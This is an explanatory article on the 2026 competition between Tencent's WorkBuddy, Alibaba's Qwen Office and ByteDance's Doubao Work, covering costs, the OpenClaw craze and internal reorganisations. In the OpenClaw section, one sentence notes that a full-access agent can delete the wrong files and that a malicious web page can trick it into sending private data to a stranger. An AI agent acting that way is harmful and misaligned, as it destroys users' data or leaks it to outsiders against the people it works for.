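# ByteDance's Doubao Work against Tencent's WorkBuddy and Alibaba's office agents in 2026

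## What is an office agent, and why did the companies turn to it?

An office agent is an AI program that takes a work goal, splits it into steps and carries them out using files, browsers and other software. In 2026 China's three largest internet companies competed to supply the agent that office workers open first. Tencent launched WorkBuddy in March. Alibaba merged three earlier agents into Qwen Office in July and opened it for public testing on 3 August. ByteDance followed on 25 August with Doubao Work, named after its consumer chatbot, Doubao. A few months earlier, all three had been spending heavily to win the general public over to their free chatbots, which brought in enormous numbers of users but very little revenue.

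### From an answer to a finished file

Suppose a sales manager has a folder of twelve monthly spreadsheets and needs slides for a meeting. With a basic chatbot, the manager pastes in some figures or uploads a file and gets back text, such as a summary, an outline for the slides or a formula. The manager still has to open the other eleven files, add up the totals, draw the charts and lay out the slides.

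An office agent starts from the folder. It lists the files, opens each one, finds that two of the months use different column names, runs a short program to merge the tables, draws the charts, and saves a finished presentation. If a step fails, the agent reads the error message and tries another way. The manager still has to check the result, since a badly merged column can produce a chart that looks fine but shows the wrong numbers. In practice, the two kinds of product are becoming harder to tell apart. *阿里将推出千问办公，旗下三款智能体合并* (吴, 2026) describes ChatGPT and Claude as converging on a single product for chat, work and code.

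Both run on a model, a trained system that reads text and produces more of it. A model alone cannot open a folder, so the agent also needs a surrounding program, which engineers call a harness. *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026) lists what a harness contains: instructions for breaking a goal into subtasks, ways to connect software, and a memory of what the agent has done so far. The harness gives the model a set of tools, which are single operations such as reading a file or running code. When the model requests a tool, the harness runs it and returns the result as text, and this repeats until the job is finished.

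All of these products also have skills and connectors. A skill is a saved set of instructions and tools that lets an agent repeat a kind of task, so that next month's sales slides come out in the same format. A connector links the agent to an outside application or data source, such as the company's customer database. Programmers know both by English names and acronyms. WorkBuddy's designers gave them everyday Chinese names, and 高 and 赵 (2026), in *腾讯、阿里、字节的AI办公大战*, count that among the reasons the product sold to people who do not code.

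Models read and write text in tokens, which are often shorter than a word, and the supplier's computing cost rises with the number of tokens. The loop just described uses many tokens because the model has to process the goal and the earlier results again at each step. Some products pass this cost on through prepaid credits, which they deduct according to the model and the size of the task. WorkBuddy users buy credits and spend them on models from several makers, according to 钛媒体's *腾讯、阿里、字节，大战AI办公*.

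### Three companies and their workplace platforms

Tencent owns WeChat, China's dominant messaging app. Alibaba runs online shopping platforms and a large cloud-computing business, and ByteDance developed TikTok. Each also owns a workplace platform where employees chat, hold meetings and keep documents. Tencent's is WeCom, Alibaba's is DingTalk, and ByteDance's is Feishu, which is called Lark outside China.

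DingTalk is the largest of the three, with about 200 million monthly users against about 100 million for WeCom and 30 million for Feishu, according to figures from the research firm QuestMobile that 深眸财经's *钉钉、飞书、企微无声「东渡」* (2026) printed in July. The figures may be older than that, since *腾讯打响“桌面”争夺战* (楷楷, 2026) gives the same numbers for DingTalk and WeCom and dates them to 2025. More recent counts show that DingTalk serves over 26 million organisations, according to *千问办公多端月活第一背后* (徐 and 周, 2026), and WeCom over 14 million, according to 紫牛新闻's *腾讯两大头部办公产品深度联合，企业微信与WorkBuddy让AI走进业务现场* (2026). Employees also use WeCom to talk to about 750 million customers a day on WeChat, whom counts of employees leave out.

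DingTalk earns much less per user than Feishu. 吴 reports 2025 revenue of over 4 billion yuan for DingTalk and over 3 billion for Feishu, or very roughly 20 yuan per monthly user for DingTalk and 100 for Feishu.

These platforms are valuable to an agent because they hold the chats, documents, meeting notes and calendars it may read to understand a task. An agent that can see last quarter's presentation and the boss's complaint about it is more likely to produce acceptable slides. This context is also hard to move to another platform. QuestMobile found that the users common to DingTalk, WeCom and Feishu make up only 0.84% of the three apps' combined users, and 徐 and 周 take this as a sign that switching is difficult. That inference is a little hasty, because the figure seems to count only people who use all three apps and leave out those who use two.

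### The Spring Festival campaigns

In February 2026 the companies were spending their money on chatbots. Tencent began handing out 1 billion yuan in cash through its chatbot Yuanbao on 1 February. Alibaba followed on 6 February with a 3 billion yuan programme, mostly vouchers for people who ordered bubble tea, groceries or tickets through its Qwen app. ByteDance outbid its rivals for a partnership with the Spring Festival Gala, the state broadcaster's Lunar New Year's Eve show, and added cash draws and prizes. Caixin Global (2026) reported that regulators warned the firms against "excessive competition".

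The companies probably spent well above the sums they announced. Wallstreetcn's *The first AI Spring Festival battle, who won?* (2026) cites Morgan Stanley's estimate that Alibaba spent over 5 billion yuan (about 200 million orders at 25 yuan a voucher) and that total spending, including a smaller campaign by the search company Baidu, passed 8 billion. The same article gives QuestMobile's counts of daily users, the number of different people who opened each app on a given day.

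| | Yuanbao (Tencent) | Qwen (Alibaba) | Doubao (ByteDance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced campaign | 1 billion yuan in cash | 3 billion yuan, mainly vouchers | Gala partnership, cash draws, 100,000 prizes |
| Estimated spending | about 1 billion yuan | over 5 billion yuan | well over 1.5 billion yuan |
| Daily users before | 7 million | 17 million | 84 million |
| Peak daily users | 40.5 million (16 February) | 73.5 million (7 February) | 145 million (16 February) |
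| Level by early March | close to where it started | well above the start | above the start |

These peaks are one firm's estimates, and other counts differ a good deal. Michigan Public (2026) noted that Alibaba gave no official number for Qwen. Tencent claimed a peak of over 50 million for Yuanbao. Pan and Goh reported for Reuters that a second tracker, AICPB, put Doubao at just over 100 million and Qwen at 30 million, the lowest of the three chatbots. The order of second and third place therefore depends on the source. The trackers agree that Qwen's use rose several times over and that Doubao finished far ahead.

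Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* describes the traffic as fading "almost as quickly as it arrived". That is a fair description of Yuanbao, but Qwen kept more of its gain, helped by Alibaba's extension of its vouchers to 3 March. People had come for the tea, and by the week of the holiday the average Qwen user was spending three minutes a day in the app, half as long as before the campaign.

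Doubao kept growing after the February peak subsided. TechNode (2026) cites QuestMobile's figure of 382 million monthly users in May, and *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告* (杨, 2026) gives 419 million for September. Qwen fell from 167 million to 158 million over the same months. ByteDance's problem was the cost of serving the users who stayed.

### What a free user costs

Once an older internet service is running, each additional free user costs almost nothing. A little advertising covers the expense, and on a messaging app each new user also makes the service more useful to the others. Companies could therefore attract users at a loss and expect to earn the money back. A chatbot uses expensive processors to answer every question, so its costs rise as more people use it. Yicai Global adds that chatbots have no comparable network effect to spread the cost, because one person's conversation with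 Doubao doesn't improve anyone else's.

高 and 赵 report, without naming a source, that after the festival Doubao was using tens of millions of yuan of computing a day, excluding the data centres that train its models, and taking in less than 1 million yuan. Assuming round figures of 30 million yuan and 150 million daily users, each user would cost about 0.20 yuan a day and bring in less than 0.01 yuan. At that rate, computing would cost about 11 billion yuan a year.

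Tencent reported an adjusted operating profit of 75.6 billion yuan for the first quarter of 2026. Without five new AI products, the profit would have been 84.4 billion yuan, and would have grown 17% instead of 9%. The 8.8 billion yuan difference includes more than the cost of free chat, because the five products include WorkBuddy and a coding tool as well as Yuanbao, and the cash giveaway fell in the same quarter.

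Soon, according to 高 and 赵, Alibaba had cut the Qwen app's growth budget from around 10 billion yuan a quarter to around 10 billion for the whole year, Tencent had slowed its advertising for Yuanbao, and ByteDance had temporarily stopped promoting Doubao. ByteDance executives toured American AI companies, including Anthropic, and came back wanting to shift resources towards business customers.

The companies had a precedent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had reached annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a year) of 1 billion dollars within about six months of its launch. Programmers paid because the agent finished work they would otherwise have had to do. Office workers are a much larger group, and 楷楷 argues that they too open an agent to get a job done, which makes them more willing to pay than people who ask a chatbot a question and leave.

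Office work does not lower computing costs, however. Caixin Global's *OpenClaw Craze Fuels Fresh AI Ambitions, Fears in China* (2026) cites the founder of the Chinese firm 53AI, who put the cost of two agent tasks on a Chinese model at about 1 yuan. At half a yuan, one task costs more than double the rough figure above for a Doubao user's entire day. A free office agent would lose money faster than a chatbot does, so the case for the move depends on somebody paying, and Chinese companies have little habit of paying for software.

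### The lobster

Those tasks ran on OpenClaw, the program through which many Chinese people outside the software trade first saw what an agent does. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer whom OpenAI has since hired, released it in November 2025 as open-source software, free for anyone to use and alter. OpenClaw is a harness that the user pairs with a model of their choice, and the resulting agent runs on the user's own machine, with access to files, email and calendars. Its logo is a red lobster, and by early March "raising a lobster" had become a national craze. Gordon describes nearly 1,000 people, including retirees and office workers, queuing outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have engineers install it on their laptops. Reuters' *OpenClaw Craze Turns Ordinary Chinese into 'Lobster' Farmers* (2026) quotes a 60-year-old retired electronics worker in Beijing who said it could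 help with "many practical things" and hoped it would organise his specialist knowledge better than a chatbot had.

The companies moved fast to make OpenClaw easier to use. Tencent's cloud unit offered one-click installation, Alibaba's cloud unit released a phone app, and Feishu, WeCom and Tencent's older messenger QQ added ways to work with OpenClaw. According to The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China’s AI Commitment*, dozens of Chinese firms released similar tools within weeks.

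Enthusiasm wore off almost as fast. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) attributes this to the time, difficulty and expense of setting up an agent without technical training. An agent with full access to a computer can also delete the wrong files, and a malicious web page can trick it into sending private data to a stranger. Government agencies and state-owned companies were warned not to install OpenClaw on work machines. Engineers who had been charging 500 yuan to install it at people's homes and offices began charging to remove it too.

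Despite the excitement about "Claw" products, few people made a habit of using them. They averaged only 600,000 to 700,000 monthly users from April to June, according to QuestMobile. 徐 and 周 argue that a general-purpose agent gave people no particular reason to open it each day, was separate from the software they already worked in, and asked for sweeping permissions that nobody was managing. An office, by contrast, has recurring tasks, a chat platform that staff already keep open, and administrators who already decide who may see what. Their article is favourable to Alibaba's product and explains the outcome after the fact, but the argument fits what a founder in the business told them, that companies pay for predictable results, fine-grained permissions and compliance.

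### Several teams at once

None of this was settled in the spring, so the companies let several teams build competing versions and waited to see which one users preferred. Chinese internet firms commonly do this with unproven products, and the industry calls it horse racing. 吴 reports that horse racing became the general response to OpenClaw. Tencent had WorkBuddy, QClaw and Marvis, and Alibaba had QoderWork, Wukong and MuleRun. ByteDance had TRAE Work, an offshoot of its coding product, and Coze, a platform for building agents, and it was also adding office functions to Doubao.

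Building several competing agents at once made some sense. Nobody yet knew whether the winner would be a separate desktop program, a feature of the workplace platform or a contact in a chat list, and with an open-source harness to copy, a small team could probably try out an idea in weeks. But the agents overlapped, customers struggled to tell them apart, and each one took engineers and scarce computing power from the others. One Alibaba employee told 高 and 赵 that those involved felt a great deal of pressure from inside the company and hardly any from outside. By July all three companies were ending these internal contests and moving people and computing power to fewer products.

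## How did Tencent's WorkBuddy take the lead?

Tencent had the easiest choice of the three companies because one of its agents, WorkBuddy, was already well ahead. The research firm Analysys counted 20.97 million visits to WorkBuddy in June, slightly more than the next two products on its list combined. A few Tencent employees who made software for programmers had built the first version in January, largely from parts they already had.

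### From CodeBuddy to WorkBuddy

Those parts came from a business that Tencent nearly gave up on. Its cloud division had bought Coding.net, a service for storing, testing and releasing code, which kept losing money. When the division cut costs and closed other unprofitable software, it nearly closed its programming tools too. Dowson Tong, the senior executive vice president who runs the division, recounts this in 钛媒体's *WorkBuddy这一年*, a collection of remarks by Tencent's executives and engineers.

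Tencent began investing in AI coding in 2022 and released CodeBuddy, its AI coding tool, in 2024. More than 90% of Tencent's engineers use it, according to 楷楷, but people in other jobs gave up when they saw a screen full of code. Wang Shengjie, who became WorkBuddy's first product manager, had worked on CodeBuddy for three years and thought that a complicated slide deck was about as hard to make as a piece of software. A coding agent already runs the loop that an office agent needs, whether the files are source code or sales spreadsheets. Tong says in an interview with 李 (2026), in *“上岸”的Agent*, that WorkBuddy has the same core and harness as CodeBuddy.

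WorkBuddy was a response to Cowork, a version of Anthropic's agent for office tasks released in early January. Wang built a prototype with a few colleagues, got a manager's approval, and had version 0.01 running inside Tencent on 17 January after two nights without sleep. 新立场's *WorkBuddy 跑出来后，钉钉飞书放下了“入口”执念* (2026), drawing on the business outlet LatePost, gives much the same account of a weekend's work. The team reused CodeBuddy's infrastructure and gave users a single box to describe what they wanted done.

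Accounts of the internal trial differ slightly. 钛媒体 reports that WorkBuddy passed 2,000 internal users on the second day, while 楷楷 reports that more than 2,000 non-technical employees were using it every day before the public test. Daily use would be much stronger evidence that employees relied on the product than a count of people who had tried it, and both accounts probably come from Tencent. Even so, the team had seven weeks to watch non-technical employees use WorkBuddy before the public could download it.

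### Launch in the middle of the lobster craze

WorkBuddy opened to the public on 9 March, during the OpenClaw craze. DoNews' *WorkBuddy*, a running list of news items, introduced it as Tencent Cloud's version of the "lobster" (OpenClaw), saying it needed no set-up and could run skills written for OpenClaw. So many people tried it that logins failed. The team apologised the next day and said it had expanded capacity tenfold.

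Good timing is therefore the best documented explanation for WorkBuddy's start. Wang rejects the claim that Tencent copied OpenClaw, and his account is supported by the fact that WorkBuddy's first version was running well over a month before the OpenClaw craze took hold in China. He also says that WorkBuddy contains none of OpenClaw's code. But WorkBuddy could still benefit from the craze even if Tencent developed it independently, and its support for OpenClaw's skills gave curious people a reason to try it.

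Timing explains much less of what happened afterwards. Dozens of similar tools had the same good timing but didn't win many regular users. Alibaba's QoderWork came out at the end of January, more than a month before WorkBuddy's public launch. Tencent's head start of more than five months over Doubao Work helps explain its lead over ByteDance, but not over Alibaba.

### Was it easier to use?

OpenClaw was hard to set up, while WorkBuddy users could download a program and log in by scanning a code with WeChat. WorkBuddy also asked for confirmation before running risky commands, and Wang deliberately made it less autonomous than OpenClaw. These differences mattered to people without technical training.

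Tencent's favourite example is a man in Changsha who left a design job in Beijing to sell steamed buns. He used to spend half an hour copying orders out of a group chat by hand, and sometimes missed one. According to a speech by Tencent Cloud's chief technology officer, retold in *汤道生没下结论，但WorkBuddy已经站到了“C位”* (李, 2026), WorkBuddy now sorts his orders and designs his menus, and his daily sales have risen from 300 buns to 800. The story shows the kind of customer CodeBuddy could never have reached, but it is Tencent's own anecdote, and we don't know how many buns he would have sold without WorkBuddy.

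Ease of use probably explains why such people chose WorkBuddy over OpenClaw, but it is a weaker explanation for why they chose it over other desktop agents. 虎嗅网's *WorkBuddy成功，是因为腾讯办公套件太烂了* (2026) compares several of them and reports no decisive gap in slides, spreadsheets, browsing or file handling. That is one person's impression from trying them, though nobody has offered a systematic comparison from the spring that contradicts it.

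Tencent's own retention figures are very weak evidence of whether office workers were coming back to WorkBuddy. In the first quarter, over 60% of active users and over 80% of paying users stayed, according to 钛媒体's *豆包和WorkBuddy，决战“上班时间”*. But these figures combine WorkBuddy with CodeBuddy, which had been on sale since 2024, and WorkBuddy had been public for only about three weeks when the quarter ended.

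### How much did WeChat help?

楷楷 credits WeChat with much of WorkBuddy's lead. Nearly everyone in China has WeChat, so hardly anyone needs to create an account to use WorkBuddy. Users can also send the agent a task from their phones and forward the results to colleagues. Wang values WeChat because an agent people can reach all day learns more about what they are working on.

Tencent could have used WeChat far more to promote WorkBuddy. 虎嗅网 points out that Tencent never gave the agent a place on the main screens of WeChat or QQ, where hundreds of millions of people would have seen it. WorkBuddy also wasn't tied to Tencent's own messaging apps, since soon after launch it could receive instructions through its rivals' platforms, DingTalk and Feishu. Tencent hasn't published how many users came through WeChat, so the argument that WeChat made WorkBuddy successful remains a commentator's opinion.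 The product itself supports a smaller claim, that WeChat made WorkBuddy easier to start and to keep using.

### Advertising and computing power

Tencent advertised WorkBuddy heavily from May onwards, according to an August report by the business outlet 界面新闻 (Jiemian), which DoNews summarised. The advertisements ran from Beijing's Zhichun Road to Shenzhen's technology park and filled the feeds of leading phone apps. Tong nevertheless told 李 in an interview published on 1 July that "WorkBuddy's spread did not come from hard promotion." Jiemian called the advertising a saturation campaign of a kind Tencent had rarely run in recent years.

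The order of events allows for Tong's version. When Tencent published its first-quarter results on 13 May, chairman Pony Ma already described WorkBuddy as one of the most widely used AI productivity agents in China. If he was right, WorkBuddy was widely used before the campaign could have had much effect. But the campaign overlapped with the later growth, including the June visits that put WorkBuddy at the top of Analysys's list. No public data separate the people who saw an advertisement from those who heard about WorkBuddy from a colleague.

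钛媒体's *腾讯 WorkBuddy，学不会豆包工作？* describes an internal letter of 25 August in which Tong admitted that the team behind Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao had put a lot of effort into promotion before the model and the product were ready, with disappointing results. Most of the users Yuanbao gained during the Spring Festival campaign had left within weeks. Advertising can bring people to an office agent, but Yuanbao's example suggests that WorkBuddy's users had found some reason to stay.

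Computing power may matter more than the advertisements, because an agent that runs out of it stops working. Tong told 李 that Tencent had been short of computing power and had given its own products priority for the past two or three years. WorkBuddy benefited from this. A start-up facing the same rush in March would have had to get ten times the capacity from another company, probably at a price it couldn't afford. But Alibaba and ByteDance have large clouds of their own, so this advantage also counts for less against them.

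### The gaps between Tencent's office apps

虎嗅网's commentator rejects most of these explanations and argues that WorkBuddy succeeded because Tencent never managed to build a proper office suite. Tencent Meeting, its video-meeting app, spreads through links that anyone can open, Tencent Docs spreads through group chats, and WeCom is strongest where a company's staff talk to customers. The teams behind these apps tried to work together in 2018 but then split up, and top management had to order them to cooperate in 2021. So employees had to move information between the apps by hand, which is the sort of work an agent can take over.

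The second half of the argument is that because Feishu is a successful suite, its owners want people to spend time in it and have little reason to build an agent that works equally well with competitors' software. WorkBuddy had no suite to protect, so it could use whatever program the task required, including Feishu.

The part of this account about Feishu's incentives is plausible, but the dates don't fit the rest well. WorkBuddy had already been growing for seven weeks when it became able to read a user's Tencent Docs library directly at the end of April, so it can't have won its first users by connecting Tencent's apps. QoderWork was also a separate desktop program with no office suite to protect, yet it had fewer visitors than WorkBuddy.

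Tencent had a working coding agent, quickly adapted it for people who don't code, and released it when the public was suddenly curious. It kept improving the product, going through more than 40 versions in the first three months. Small teams worked on different parts in parallel, which was fast but messy. Tong has described one team working on the left side of the screen, another on the right and a third on the input box, and said they could easily get in one another's way. He doesn't claim that anyone planned the result, and told Li that Tencent could not have imagined it a year earlier.

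### Selling to employers

Companies were harder to serve than individual users. An employee can give an agent the files on a laptop, but a company has to know who may see what and who is responsible for the agent's mistakes. On 5 June Tencent released an enterprise edition with a management console, where administrators set permissions and monitor usage. It also added shared projects, in which staff and agents work from the same materials, and "digital employees", which are agents that run in the cloud around the clock.

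Tong compared the plan to the history of Tencent Meeting, in which people begin using a product on their own and their employer later pays for a version it can control. The enterprise edition went on sale less than three months after the public launch, when many potential customers presumably already had staff using the free version. By October Tencent claimed the edition was "covering" half of China's 500 largest companies, which could mean anything from a few accounts at each company to its whole workforce.

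Tencent then turned to the public sector. On 16 June Tencent Cloud announced the trial of an AI system for the government of Guangdong, its home province, and a version of WorkBuddy that would "soon" open to all the province's civil servants. They would use it for work such as drafting official documents and comparing a dozen policy papers to answer one enquiry. After the spring's warnings about OpenClaw, it was valuable to Tencent that a provincial government was willing to adopt a similar product. IT168's *腾讯WorkBuddy覆盖50%中国企业500强，完成90亿次任务请求* (2026) reports that Guangdong's government data agency had deployed WorkBuddy's security features by October. The number of civil servants using the agent is not public.

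### QClaw, Marvis and the third strategic product

Tencent still had other agents that clearly overlapped with WorkBuddy. The team behind its PC Manager utility had built QClaw, a consumer agent, directly on OpenClaw, and it passed a million users in a week of testing. Tencent followed in May with Marvis, an assistant that organises files and changes computer settings on request, and has six built-in agents that run all day.

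QClaw's product manager, Zhang Shuyu, left on 29 June and denied that QClaw and WorkBuddy had been competing, saying the same team managed both. On 20 July, Tencent moved QClaw's business into Cloud Product Department Six, which it had created in April for CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy. Zhang may have meant only that both teams answered to the same executives. The transfer put QClaw under the department that ran WorkBuddy, the more successful product, and Tencent kept QClaw going.

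This was a small change compared with what Alibaba and ByteDance were doing that month. 新立场 notes that the company in front had reorganised its old office business the least. Tencent left WeCom in the business group that runs WeChat, while WorkBuddy belongs to the cloud division. That spared WorkBuddy a merger while it was growing, but any deeper link with WeCom needed agreement between two powerful parts of the company.

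界面新闻 reported in August that WorkBuddy was one of Tencent's highest-priority AI applications. According to the report, Pony Ma attended its product meetings, and Tencent quickly approved most of the team's requests for computing power, engineers and marketing money. Some employees were calling it Tencent's third strategic product, after QQ and WeChat. TechNode's *Tencent reportedly makes WorkBuddy a top strategic AI priority* (2026) gave a similar account in English. Both reports rely on unnamed people in the cloud division, who had a strong incentive to promote their own product. In October, Tong confirmed the general idea on the record, calling WorkBuddy a very important strategic product "at this stage", but he added that Tencent's capital was limited and every investment had a ceiling.

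### Opening the platform

On 2 September Tencent let outside companies build on WorkBuddy's agent. More than 100 partners joined at the start, including over 30 software providers, according to TechNode's *Tencent opens WorkBuddy to third-party developers with 100+ partners* (2026). One of the nine co-branded devices is a pair of smart glasses whose camera and microphone record a meeting, while WorkBuddy works out what the wearer needs and writes the minutes. Other partners put WorkBuddy into headphones, microphones and recording cards.

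Tencent gains new places where people can reach WorkBuddy, and material from conversations that don't take place on a computer. The partners get an agent without building one, but they are not committed to it. An executive at one hardware partner told Yicai Global that the company was considering adding other agents too (*Tencent Launches WorkBuddy Open Platform With Access to Underlying Agent Capabilities*).

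By the end of October Tencent counted more than 50,000 partners and developers and over 200,000 skills. Anyone can write a skill, so the total is a poor measure of quality. Reporters asked Tong what would keep customers from leaving if everything was so open. He replied that skills are only text and that customers can take them along. He said he would like the product to be sticky, but no single company can meet every need of so many users. Tencent is betting that people will stay because so much works with WorkBuddy, which is risky while competitors can copy its openness.

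### Buddy One

In the August letter, Tong had promised to connect WorkBuddy with WeCom, Tencent Docs, Tencent Meeting and ima, an app for storing and searching one's own notes and documents. A joint version with WeCom came out on 14 October. Buddy One, which Tencent announced on 29 October for individual users, includes most of the other promised connections.

Once a user links accounts through a free Buddy One ID, WorkBuddy can search the documents, meeting records and ima notes the user has authorised, and cite its sources when it answers. Credits bought for WorkBuddy also work in Docs, ima and Tencent's new online drive, which stores files for the other three. WorkBuddy used to connect to other Tencent products, but 李 observes that the products now run on WorkBuddy, whose harness powers the AI features in Docs, ima and the drive.

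Tencent says its office apps share one account, one pool of credits and one pool of data, according to 财经网's *腾讯汤道生：WorkBuddy 将开放架构，支持企业自建 Agent 网络* (2026). The last claim overstates how much data they share. 郑 reports in *腾讯系办公开始围着workbuddy转* that the apps cannot yet share what an agent remembers from earlier work, and that employees' WeCom chats can be reached only through a separate agent. Customers also limit the data WorkBuddy can use. The tissue-paper maker C&S Paper had opened nearly 1,300 WorkBuddy accounts by 10 October, but it had not let the agent into its core database. Instead, it built a separate store of selected data, with different permissions for different staff.

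At the press interview that day, a reporter asked when Tencent would merge its many agents, since users might not want so many. In 界面新闻's *对话腾讯汤道生* (2026), Tong answered that people could already work in WorkBuddy without thinking about the separate products. For example, he said, if people gradually stopped using the separate version of Tencent Meeting and were happy to hold meetings in WorkBuddy, Tencent would have to decide whether it still needed to maintain another client.

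Tong was talking about dropping the meeting client, the program a person installs and opens. The meeting service could keep running behind WorkBuddy without it. But he thought a separate product had good reason to exist for people who want only one function or find a dedicated program quicker. Habits are hard to change in the short term, he said, and Tencent would follow what users chose. Zheng adds that the company does not intend to push anyone from one product to another.

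So the remark describes a possibility, without a date. Tencent Meeting would also be one of the harder programs to retire, because so many people join as guests through a link from a client or school and have no need for an office agent. Buddy One has also integrated Meeting less than the other apps. WorkBuddy can search Meeting's records, but 郑 doesn't list Meeting among the products that share credits or run on WorkBuddy's harness.

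## Why did Alibaba build three agents and then merge them?

Tencent left WorkBuddy with the department that had built it. Alibaba also had a favourite among its three agents, QoderWork, which a small team had adapted from a coding tool in much the same way as WorkBuddy. But in July, Alibaba handed QoderWork to Chen Yusen, who had led the development of a different agent. A month later, it introduced Qwen Office to replace all three.

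### Three teams and three places to work

| | QoderWork | Wukong | MuleRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Q-Team, led by Ding Yu | DingTalk, led by Chen Hang | S-Team, led by Chen Yusen |
| Launch | 30 January 2026, by invitation | 17 March 2026, by invitation | September 2025 |
| Intended user | office workers with documents and data to handle | companies that use DingTalk | small businesses and individuals, mainly abroad |
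| Where it works | on the user's own computer | inside a company's DingTalk accounts and on its computers | in the cloud |

All three agents originated in the first half of 2025, when Alibaba's managers noticed that Claude and other American products were moving into coding and office work. According to 虎嗅网, Q-Team and S-Team were small groups whose leaders often dealt directly with Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu.

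Q-Team made tools for programmers and released a coding agent, Qoder, in August 2025. Early in 2026 it tried the same technology on ordinary office work. Five people without a product manager built the first version of QoderWork in seven days, according to 钛媒体's *新Qoder“不止于编程”，阿里AI办公赛马又起*. Qoder (2026) presented it as an agent that sorts files, analyses data and writes documents by operating applications the user has authorised. It later connected to DingTalk, Feishu, WeChat and WeCom, and customers could use it without buying Alibaba's office software.

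QoderWork's head start over WorkBuddy was shorter than the January date suggests, because only invited testers could use it at first. 钛媒体 dates the first public version to 12 February, while CnTechPost's *Alibaba fully opens desktop AI agent QoderWork to boost workplace productivity* (2026) dates the full release to 3 March. QoderWork was therefore open to the public between six days and three and a half weeks before WorkBuddy.

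Alibaba designed Wukong around the company rather than the individual's computer. DingTalk's engineers rebuilt the platform's functions as text commands, so that an agent could fill in an approval form or update a spreadsheet without clicking through screens made for people. Wukong used a company's existing DingTalk accounts and permissions. Alibaba (2026) also promised sandboxes, which are closed-off environments where an agent's mistakes can do less damage, and planned to add its shopping and payment services as skills. Chen Hang, DingTalk's founder, pushed the project hard. KrASIA's *Alibaba’s Wukong recasts DingTalk as part of AI-native work platform* reports that Alibaba renamed the business unit that includes DingTalk the Wukong business unit.

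MuleRun ran long tasks in the cloud for people with repetitive work and no technical training. 智东西's *突发！阿里AI产线大整合，92年陈宇森统管三大Agent* (2026) describes Chen Yusen's approach as putting standard operating procedures first and the model second. This means the agent mostly follows a fixed routine and relies less on the model to decide what to do.

*AI办公，阿里得靠“千问办公”换个打法* (窦, 2026) reports that MuleRun had business customers in 43 countries and regions, including Japan, Brazil and Mexico, and that 34% of users paid more than 200 dollars in a month. Paying users were active on 2.6 working days a week and completed 13 tasks, or about five on each active day. Those are good signs for a paid product, and 200 dollars a month is a lot for office software. But without the number of customers, we can't tell whether the 34% means a few dozen people or many thousands.

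### The cost of keeping all three

Sources disagree on whether Alibaba meant these teams to compete. An employee told 吴 that the three products had ended up competing with each other inside the company. 虎嗅网 reports that Q-Team and S-Team served different people and so were not competing. It also reports that managers had considered combining the products in 2025 but settled for sharing technology.

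Both accounts could be right about different periods. In early 2026 Alibaba began to promote MuleRun for general tasks, Wukong had its own desktop program, and QoderWork connected to DingTalk. A company on DingTalk could now use Wukong inside the platform or link QoderWork to it, and buyers couldn't tell from the names which to choose. Alibaba was also dividing its engineers and computing power among the three agents.

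By June QoderWork was ahead of Wukong. Eddie Wu told its team that it ranked first among the group's AI tools in daily users, weekly users and token use. That ranking can't have included the Qwen chatbot, which had many millions of daily users, so it probably covered the tools that Alibaba's own employees use. Outside the company, Analysys counted 7.88 million visits to QoderWork in June, six times as many as to Wukong. One employee quoted by 窦 now used almost only QoderWork and rarely opened Wukong, which had trouble editing DingTalk documents correctly.

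These figures were a reason to close Wukong, or at least to reassign its engineers, but a weaker reason to merge it with the other agents. Alibaba wanted to combine the products because each had something the others lacked: QoderWork could handle files on a laptop, MuleRun could keep working in the cloud, and Wukong had access to DingTalk's accounts and approval processes.

### Chen Yusen takes over

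The merger followed a dispute over how DingTalk treated its staff. In early June a former employee posted a long essay on Alibaba's internal website about the rise and fall of an AI project called ONE and how its team was managed. On 10 June a committee representing Alibaba's senior partners criticised the management methods as contrary to company culture. Chen Hang stepped down as DingTalk's chief executive the next day, and Chen Yusen replaced him. It was DingTalk's second change of leader in 15 months.

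Chen Yusen, born in 1992, founded the network security company Chaitin Tech at 22. Alibaba Cloud later bought it (杨, 2026, *报道称阿里拟整合 QoderWork、悟空、MuleRun 三大 Agent 产品*). He knew about security and agents but had no conventional background in selling business software, which is DingTalk's main source of income.

Chen Yusen combined the MuleRun and Wukong engineers within about a week and announced the change to staff on 18 June. MuleRun's chief technology officer, Shu Junliang, took charge of the joint team. Chen also brought DingTalk's sales, delivery and customer-support staff into one department.

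QoderWork came next. In early July, Q-Team was about two weeks from a major release and planned to compete directly with WorkBuddy for at least several more months. Then managers told the team it no longer had to work weekends. 高 and 赵 report that QoderWork and just over ten of its staff moved to Chen Yusen's organisation. Some carried their things to DingTalk's Hangzhou headquarters that same night, and all of them had moved within a week. Ding Yu kept Qoder and the business of selling to programmers.

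Alibaba confirmed the merger on 2 July, having chosen the most successful of the three products and given it to the leader of another team. 钛媒体 argues that Chen Yusen won control because he already had MuleRun, Wukong, DingTalk's customers and a sales force, while Ding Yu had the better product but no comparable way to reach corporate customers. That would explain the decision, but it is a columnist's inference. 虎嗅网's sources give the simpler explanation that Chen Yusen had shown at MuleRun that he knew how to build agents.

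Alibaba tested Qwen Office on a small scale in late July and opened it for public testing on 3 August, the same day it released a new flagship model, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Releases New Qwen Model, Consolidates AI Office Tools* (2026). People could use it on the web or as a desktop program, and versions inside DingTalk followed.

So when ByteDance launched Doubao Work three weeks later, Alibaba's entry was Qwen Office rather than QoderWork. People could still download QoderWork, but as of the end of August, Qoder had listed no updates to it since 15 July. Alibaba had promised existing users a seamless upgrade in which they would lose nothing, but some paying customers complained on the social network Xiaohongshu that they still didn't know what would happen to their subscriptions.

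### Was Qwen Office really a new product?

The business magazine Caijing and the technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网) disagree about how Alibaba built Qwen Office. In Caijing, 吴 reports that Alibaba used QoderWork as the base because Wukong had long been half-finished and MuleRun mainly served customers abroad. QoderWork also had the most users and the best reputation. Huxiu reports that the team built Qwen Office anew with technology from all three products, rather than upgrading any one of them.

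Alibaba's launch announcement describes Qwen Office as "built on the core capabilities" of QoderWork, MuleRun and Wukong, which is consistent with either explanation.

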